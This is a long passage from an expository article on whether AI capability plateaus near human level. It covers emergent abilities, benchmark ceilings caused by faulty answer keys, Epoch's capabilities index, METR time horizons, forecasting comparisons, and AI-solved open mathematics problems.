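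The table uses the same arithmetic as the 20-step task. A model must produce 20 correct tokens in a row, and its loss on those tokens halves from one row to the next. If the loss follows a power law with no floor, each row requires the same multiple of the previous row's compute.

| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.00001% |
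| 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 61% |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 78% |
| 0.00625 | 99.4% | 88% |

The loss follows one straight line on logarithmic axes throughout, but the last column seems to show an ability that appears suddenly and later levels off.

Schaeffer's explanation has held up for many tasks but not all. Lourie and colleagues noted in 2025 that some abilities still appear abruptly under a less strict metric. Since Schaeffer's work, researchers have concentrated on forecasting the jumps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two approaches from 2024: PassUntil, which measures even very small chances of solving a problem, and a method that trains small models further on a task so that the jump comes earlier.

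The most successful forecast so far is from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They studied GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a family of models called Delphi. Without help, the models scored almost nothing up to $10^{22}$ operations of training compute. The researchers therefore made the problems easier by degrees. They showed the model the beginning of a worked solution, or the solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from $9\times10^{18}$ operations upwards scored above 7%. They then fitted a single surface to all the results:

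$$\text{score} = \max\big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

$C$ is the logarithm of compute, $H$ is the amount of help, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger hint acts much like a larger model, so results with hints show where a small model is on the curve even when its unaided score is zero. Setting $H$ to zero forecasts the unaided score. The team took hints from the stronger model and fitted the curve only to models with up to $10^{20}$ operations of compute, then predicted the score of a model with a thousand times that compute. The prediction was within three points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families, and with two harder benchmarks included, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

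Sudden jumps, then, are no longer evidence that scores are unpredictable in principle. But someone has to name the test in advance, and the hints require a correct solution or a model that can already do the task. If nobody has solved a problem, there are no hints to give, so the method is least useful for abilities beyond those of the best people. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint still applies to those abilities. They argued that one can test the claim that "loss will keep falling", but can test "new abilities will emerge" only if it specifies which abilities and when.

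### Trends that stop without warning

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader objection in mid-2024 on their site AI Snake Oil. They wrote that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, and that no comparable regularity guarantees new abilities. They also argued that no exponential trend lasts forever, and that you can't tell from the trend line when it is about to level off. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and stopped in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that faster clocks cost too much and no longer did much for overall performance. Aeroplane speeds stopped rising in the 1970s, when airlines began to care more about saving fuel. In their view, language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or scaling might already be over.

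Nothing in OpenAI's loss curve indicated beforehand that it would flatten, or that the flat stretch would end in a steep drop. Extrapolating from a plateau is therefore as unreliable as extrapolating from a trend.

Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that scaling might already be finished has held up less well. Since they wrote, loss has fallen by about a fifth at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and models have solved mathematical problems that no expert had been able to solve. The two could fairly reply that they saw virtually no chance of *scaling alone* leading to human-level general intelligence, and that much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and better algorithms. But that reply limits what their objection implies about capability, which can improve by other means. OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat in 2024 and 2025 while scores rose. Similarly, in Narayanan and Kapoor's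 processor example, clock speed stopped rising partly because it was no longer what held computers back.

They were also too pessimistic about forecasting new abilities. They accepted that emergent abilities would become predictable if someone found a metric that changes smoothly, but thought such metrics were hard to find. Hints now provide such a metric for tests with known solutions.

The core of the objection has a mathematical counterpart. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) introduced a formula for curves made of several straight segments on logarithmic axes, joined by smooth bends. It extrapolated better than simpler formulas on most of the image and language tasks tested. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues extended the formula to several inputs at once in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). They also looked for the limits of such forecasts, using a puzzle on which a small network makes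 no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improves. The formula predicted the improvement only from measurements close enough to the bend. Forecasts from measurements too far from the bend failed even in a simulation without random noise.

Measurements far below human level can't show whether a curve bends there, so only measurements near or above that level count as evidence. We have many of these for predicting ordinary web text, because models passed people at that task years ago. In research mathematics, models overtook the best people only in 2026, so we have very few, and they might not show a bend that comes a little further on.

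## Benchmarks written and marked by people

Most measurements near human level come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People write the questions and usually the official answers. On many graphs, scores climb steeply, pass the human score and flatten a little above it. A plateau in ability near human level would produce this pattern, but so would steady growth in ability, because of how people make and use benchmarks.

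The maximum score on these benchmarks is 100%, and experts often score 80% or 90%, which leaves little room above them. The questions are also limited to ones that somebody could answer. The reviewers' instructions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects, require answers that are "known or solvable". A model that could also answer questions that no expert can would get no credit for it. Some of the official answers are wrong. Once models have passed the human score, people stop working on the test, so the graph ends there.

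Suppose that 6% of a test's official answers are wrong. A perfect solver scores 94%, and an expert who is right 90% of the time scores about 85% ($0.94 \times 0.90$), ignoring the few cases where the expert's mistake matches the official one. A model can therefore beat the expert by at most about nine points, however much better it is. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the expert scores 93%, and one that makes a hundredth as many scores 93.9%, so the second tenfold improvement adds less than one point.

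Experts may also share the misconceptions of the people who wrote the key. In the extreme case, the expert gives the key's wrong answer on every faulty question and is wrong on another 4% of the questions. This expert is still right 90% of the time but scores 96%, two points more than the perfect solver.

### Faulty questions on MMLU

An error rate of 6% is realistic for a benchmark. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to virology, was for years the standard measure of a language model's knowledge. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, based on 14 experts' checks of 100 questions from each subject. These errors include unclear questions as well as wrong answers in the key, so a perfect solver might still get some of the flawed questions right.

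The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, Gema and colleagues found that 57% of the questions they checked were faulty, and 33% had the wrong official answer. Ten leading models all scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, which looks like a plateau. On the sound questions alone, all ten scored between 86% and 93%, and one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place to joint first.

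In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised the official answers during pretraining. Memorisation can raise scores above the limit that wrong official answers would otherwise set.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models were scoring above 90% on MMLU by early 2026. The test's makers had estimated expert accuracy at about 90%, based partly on the scores of top candidates in real exams. Models levelled off close to the expert figure, but this was also close to the highest score that the test's faulty questions allow.

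### GPQA from launch to retirement

GPQA gives a clearer sequence of dates. David Rein and colleagues published it in November 2023. It is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a web search would not answer. Developers usually report scores on its hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond.

LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results, lists several human scores. Experts who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% with unrestricted use of the web, and guessing gives 25%. On the Diamond questions, the experts scored 81.3%. Rein's team chose those questions partly because experts had agreed with the official answers, which inflates the experts' score. OpenAI later recruited its own experts, who scored about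 70% on the same questions.

| Date | Model | Score on GPQA Diamond | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | about 39% | GPQA's makers |
| September 2024 | o1 | about 78% | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.1% | Artificial Analysis |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45% | Vals AI |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.4% | Epoch AI |

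Scores passed the highest human baseline in late 2024, while they were still rising by ten points in three months. They flattened later, between about 88% and 96%, where faulty questions begin to limit scores. Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or 16, might be invalid. If so, a perfect solver would get the other 182 right and guess about four of the invalid ones correctly, scoring 94%.

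LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists a score of 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, or about 191 right answers. If Epoch's estimate is correct, the model matched the official answer on at least nine of the 16 invalid questions. Probably fewer questions are invalid, or the expected answer is often recognisable despite the flaw. The model may also have seen some answers in training. 0dev's summary, *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, estimated the original test's ceiling at 92–93%, which the best scores have since passed. It also reported that top models reached about 98% on a cleaned version.

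The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because scores have saturated. On its results page, *GPQA Diamond*, the first and third models are 0.75 points apart. The two scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the table differ by 1.35 points, so the choice of tester now affects the score more than the choice among the top models.

### Errors in harder tests

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to restore room for scores to rise. Its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer. When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026).

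Rejecting questions that models can answer makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of questions whose official answers are wrong. For example, if 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong official answers and models can answer 80% of the sound ones, the filter leaves 190 sound questions. Nearly all 50 faulty ones stay, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and reviewers then have to find them.

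Audits have found many faulty questions in physics benchmarks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 text-only physics questions from the same exam, which examined 98 that had been marked as failures. It traced 86 of these to faults in the benchmark, four to the grader, and eight to the model. Without the 86, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. The higher score may be somewhat too high, because an audit of failures does not catch faulty questions on which the model happened to match the answer key. The same paper reports errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a test of condensed matter theory, also written by experts.

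Coding benchmarks have a similar problem even though a computer does the marking. SWE-Bench Pro asks a model to change real software, then runs tests on the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If every broken task rejected correct work, pass rates could not exceed about 70%, yet they had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Human reviewers found the opposite fault in 9.4% of tasks, where the tests were so thin that they accepted incomplete work. Such tasks raise scores, so benchmark errors can make a model look stronger than it is as well as weaker.

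Better auditing helps find flawed questions. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a method that flags suspicious questions for experts to review, and up to 84% of those it flagged across nine benchmarks were problematic. But an expert still has to decide which answer is right, and this gets harder as models overtake the experts.

### When the experts' solutions were wrong

Physicists faced this difficulty in October 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. The answers, usually numbers, were easy to check and hard to guess. One problem was to calculate a quantity called the Page time in a model of a black hole. The solver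 had to find a paper on a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and solve them numerically.

The team let AI agents search the web and run programs, but gave them no hints. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two open-weight models 27 and 21. Each agent attempted the full set only once, so a rerun might change these numbers slightly.

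At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. Chandra and colleagues took the disagreements back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to these problems were all right. The one problem it still failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No agent solved it, and the expected solution relied on a play on the terms of the question.

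If the team had trusted its answer key, Astra's score would have levelled off at a lower value. With five wrong solutions in the key, for example, Astra would have scored 88%, and a reader could easily have assumed that the missing 12% were the hardest physics problems. The errors were found only because someone checked the problems where Astra's answer differed from the key. That check would have missed any mistake that a specialist and Astra had both made.

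Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents now match world experts at such calculations and may have surpassed them. The test can't show whether they have surpassed them, because specialists had solved every problem, sometimes with the help of AI, and Astra had only one left to solve. The test also covers only the calculations in physics. In the team's experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when stuck, and they have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

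### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, since a better kind of model might still pull ahead.

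Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in the scores. If these models score $s_1$ and $s_5$ on a test of $n$ questions, then

$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{SE(s_1)^2 + SE(s_5)^2}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues also tried using only the top three models. With the top three scores from Vals AI, GPQA Diamond has an index of 0.99.

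Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation, and 14 of these scored at least 0.9. The count depends heavily on the square root of $n$ in the formula, which they chose so that a few enormous tests would not dominate. The formula treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the first model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth 88%, the index is 0.41, but with the full 10,000 it would be almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category, out of five. The index also uses the best model's score as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which all the top models are stuck at 40% could count as saturated.

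Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference is not statistically significant. In a joint analysis of all the factors, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. Secret questions made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

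Akhtar and colleagues deliberately left human scores out of their definition. Models that reach the human score can still differ from one another, so the test can remain informative, as GPQA did for well over a year. Human scores are also often missing or poorly measured. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a benchmark taken by 189 people aged 19 to 78. The published data contain no individual information, so nobody can work out from them how the best participants or the graduates scored.

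### Where people are already near the limit

The best evidence for a real slowdown at human level comes from speech transcription and image labelling. In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, observed that progress is usually faster while a system is catching up with people and slower once it has passed them. He argued that people are already close to the optimal error rate on tasks they do well. The optimal error rate is the lowest any system could achieve from the same input, and is the counterpart of the irreducible loss. If a recording is so noisy that 4% of the words are unrecoverable, and people get 5% wrong, a perfect system can beat them by only one percentage point.

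Ng's other reason is that people can help a system only while they are better at the task. They can label more examples, explain how they recognised something the system missed, and provide an error rate to aim for. He did not extend the argument to tasks that people do poorly, such as recommending books, choosing advertisements or predicting the stock market. Computers had already overtaken most people at these.

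Even where the argument applies, human level depends on which people are measured. In Ng's example of diagnosing X-rays, an untrained person has an error rate of 15%, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a team of doctors who discuss each image 2%, so the optimal error rate is at most 2%. A system with a 4% error rate does better than the experienced doctor but could still halve its errors.

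Speech recognition fits Ng's account well. In 2016, Microsoft found that professional transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on a standard set of telephone conversations, and that its own system did equally well. A year later, IBM measured an error rate of 5.1% for other transcribers. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, fits less well. With five guesses allowed per image, the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an error rate of 5.1% after practising, and a second person had one of 12%. Networks passed Karpathy in 2015 and later got below 2%. More than a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, and people who easily recognise a dog may be far from the optimal error rate at naming its breed.

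When a benchmark's answers are human judgements, the quality of those judgements can also create a plateau. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters marked the same 140 recordings of people speaking a second language. One rater's marks correlated with the average of all 80 at only about 0.6. The reliability of a single rater's fluency marks was 0.371, so even a perfect scorer would have a correlation of only about 0.61 ($\sqrt{0.371}$) with them. An engineer who used one rater's marks as the answer key would see progress stop at about the level of an individual human. Using the average of all 80 raters instead raises the highest possible correlation to 0.99, although the recordings and each rater's skill are unchanged. Measured against that average, the automated scorer did better than the typical single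 rater.

Ng's first reason therefore implies a plateau at the optimal error rate, which is near human performance only on tasks that people do nearly optimally. It doesn't apply to theoretical physics, where specialists took a day to do a calculation and sometimes got it wrong. His second reason applies more widely, because on any task for which people must provide the answers, their help becomes less useful as the system overtakes them. It is weaker where a program can check the result, as with code or formal proofs.

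### Mistakes that people seldom make

Models also fail at some things that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, in which a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on every repeated attempt. The five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on this standard, with an average of 85.8%. If a model always answers three variants correctly but gets the fourth right on three attempts out of four, it fails the family, though 94% of its answers are correct. When one success in several attempts was enough, all five models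 scored 100%, so they could do the tasks but not reliably.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The main types were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Limits on what people can teach the models are an unlikely cause, since people count mugs almost perfectly and could label any number of pictures. The weakness probably lies in how the models process images.

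The size of the gap between models and people is less certain. Kelly and colleagues wrote each family around a question that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once in four attempts, so the test over-represents questions that models tend to get wrong. They also chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a lower standard than answering every variant correctly every time.

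People also make mistakes on easy questions. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and the benchmark's makers have since crossed out their claim that people outperform every model tested. With only nine participants, one person scoring 16 points below the others would lower the human average by 1.8 points, as much as its lead over Claude Fable.

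## Scales that do not stop at human scores

Combining many tests into one scale can avoid the ceiling of a single test, because harder tests can still separate the best models when easier ones no longer do. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index draws on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and "agentic" work, in which a model acts through software. Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), where they applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

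### Joining tests end to end

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that converts loss to score, $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the recorded scores. It uses no release dates or compute figures, so the method does not force ability to rise steadily over time.

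Three invented tests show how this extends the scale. All have a slope of 1, and no model takes all of them.

| Model | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | not taken | not taken | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | not taken | 3 |
| 3 | not taken | 88% | 27% | 5 |
| 4 | not taken | not taken | 73% | 7 |

With a slope of 1, the gap between ability and difficulty is $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the score. On the easy test the gap is about 1 for model 1 and 3 for model 2, so model 2 is two units better. Model 3 is two units above model 2 on the middle test, and model 4 is two units above model 3 on the hard test. Model 4 is therefore six units above model 1, although they have no test in common. On the easy test alone, models 2, 3 and 4 would score 95%, 99.3% and 99.9%, which looks like a plateau.

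The chain breaks if no model takes both the easy and the middle test, because adding ten units to the abilities of models 3 and 4 and to the difficulty of the tests they took would then change none of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Even with enough overlap, the scores determine only differences in ability, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

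The index does not mark a human level. One could add people by treating them as another model, but different tests would probably give different estimates of their ability. If experts score 90% on the middle test and 60% on the hard one, their estimated ability is 5.2 from the middle test and 6.4 from the hard one. A slowdown at human level would still show up as a bend in the trend, as long as the collection includes a test that is neither too easy nor too hard for the best models.

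Errors in the answer keys could make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. The formula assumes that scores can reach 100%, so on a test where 6% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect solver would seem to be only 2.75 units above the test's difficulty. Training aimed at the benchmarks makes progress look faster than it is, because it raises scores by more than it raises general ability.

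### The index through 2026

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When they allowed the trend's slope to change once, they found that it rose in April 2024 from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, just short of the doubling they required to call it an acceleration. On artificial data with no change of slope, their procedure still detected an acceleration 38% of the time, so the April 2024 change needs support from other evidence.

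Using later data, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the index scores of record-setting models with and without training to reason in writing. Scores rose by 6 points a year among the models without it, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026. All 13 reasoning models lie within about two points of their line, including the latest, Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5.

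In this stretch, models overtook people on GPQA Diamond, one of the better-known tests. The highest expert score falls between the scores of o1 (143 on the index) and o3 (147). The trend did not bend there or in the next 15 points.

No model released between June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, and by then the trend line had reached 164.5. Epoch's 90% interval for the next record was 161 to 170, so the delay was ordinary. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, which agrees with Epoch's to within about two points for several older models. Epoch's trend line implied about 168 for a leading model in mid-November, with an interval of roughly 165 to 174. If the slope has changed since June, it has probably become steeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports faster progress, estimating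 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The straightness of the line means less than it seems to, because the units depend on the assumed S-curve. A differently shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, which could turn a steady rise into a gentle bend, but it would not hide an abrupt change at one level of ability. A single score also hides differences between skills, so gains in some could offset a plateau in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images.

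### Measuring tasks by their length

METR's time horizons use a unit that is easier to interpret. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people need two, four and eight hours, the task's length is four hours. METR then fits an S-curve to a model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

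Here $t$ is the length of the task, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If a model with a 50% horizon of five hours completes 80% of one-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is one hour.

The horizon describes how long people take on a task, not how long the model works or can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that its times probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people METR pays know much less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day. For some tasks, the time is an expert's estimate because there is no reliable measurement.

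In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period measured and every 130.8 days since 2023, which is growth of 3.6 times and seven times a year. That month Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The longest at the time was about five hours, reached by Claude Opus 4.5. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

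The 95% confidence interval for that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite contained only 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually completes. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond all of them, and the estimate depends on extrapolating the fitted curve past the data. In February, METR (2026) described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated.

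Longer tasks are expensive to add. Three successful attempts at a one-month task take three months of skilled work, and failed attempts add more work without contributing to the average. Somebody must also have finished each task, or an expert must at least be able to guess how long it would take. Nobody knows how many hours a person would need for a problem that people cannot solve, so the scale extends only as far as long human projects.

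*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new suite that METR published in November 2026, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Going from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, which happened in less than a year. Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of 2026 was therefore about right.

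If models were levelling off below human level, the doubling time of METR's time horizon would lengthen, but it has shortened. A plateau exactly at human level could instead make the horizon rise past the longest tasks in the suite, where METR could no longer measure it. An engineer who can do a one-day task can usually also do a one-month task, given a month, and a model with that engineer's abilities would succeed on long tasks about as often as the engineer does. Rising horizons are therefore good evidence that models have not stalled below human level on this kind of work, but weaker evidence about whether they will keep improving once they reach it.

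### Forecasting events

Neither people nor models have an answer key when they forecast real events, because the outcomes aren't known until later. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

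The Brier score has a floor much like the one for loss. If an event's true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

A better forecaster can remove only the first term on the right. For an event with a true probability of 30%, even a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.21. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' score better forecasting could remove, so a slowdown in AI progress just past their level could mean that superforecasters were already near the lowest achievable score.

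Language models' forecasting scores improved steadily toward those of superforecasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where zero is a perfect score. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Language models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would reach zero about five years after passing the superforecasters, so progress on this measure has to slow within that time however capable models become. A later update, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, measured a gap of 0.017 and a gain of 0.015 over the previous year. It projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

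AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results as of July 2026. ForecastBench has two types of question. Dataset questions ask about series such as share prices or economic statistics, and 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on these in preliminary results. Market questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median. It searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones, and combines the forecasts of several models.

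Across both types of question, the accuracy of Cassi's system did not differ significantly from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Nor did that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore do not rule out equal accuracy, but they do not prove it or show that the systems are better.

The human baseline is weak. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the latest models answered none of their initial questions. The institute therefore has to adjust for question difficulty, which raises the same overlap problem as stitching benchmarks together. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to comparing improving systems with a baseline fixed two years ago. The institute accepts that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters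 for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in April the superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better). Scott Alexander's July post on Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, used a different graph to estimate that the best systems were at about 31 points and top professional forecasters at 36, with parity about six months away. Several people in the field told him that this underestimated the systems.

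Market questions are also a problem because forecasters see the current market price before they answer, so anyone can get a good score by copying it. In August, Dominus (2026) recalculated the results for all 527 forecasters, both people and AI systems, that ForecastBench had tested. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

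The market price could therefore create a plateau that looks like one at human level. A system that gets better at using the price will approach the superforecasters, who are already close to it, and then stop improving unless it has better information than the market. A plateau on dataset questions would be easier to interpret, and the best systems seem to have passed the superforecasters on those. The trend shows no slowdown up to parity, but there are only a few months of results beyond it, measured against an old baseline.

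### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest case of a scale that starts beyond what humans have achieved. Experts have no answers to score a model against, but mathematicians or a computer can check a model's proof.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had fallen in the six months before early December 2026. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent rate was 16 times the old record. Some of the solutions came from AI systems working alone and others from people with heavy AI help.

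Recent results on the Riemann hypothesis followed one another quickly. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. For more than a century, mathematicians could not even prove that there were no zeros to the right of some line with real part less than 1. In October 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8, and a computer checked the proof. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models.

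OpenAI's October result was one of 722 manuscripts released on the same day. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to the collection, describes 372 groups of results in 17 areas of mathematics. About 60% of the groups include a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A rough keyword search of the summaries found about 50 groups that disprove a conjecture or give a counterexample.

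djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer might do by searching enormous numbers of cases without much understanding. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The number of problems a system solves depends on how many it attempts as well as on its ability. A company can run many copies of a model at once, so a system no better than a good mathematician might solve many problems that few people had tried. This explains solutions to obscure problems better than solutions to famous ones. Generations of excellent mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and more attempts of the same quality would probably have kept failing. When people obtained results with AI help, it's also hard to tell how much of the ability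 was the model's. But mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades without such models, and the rate of solutions changed when the models arrived.

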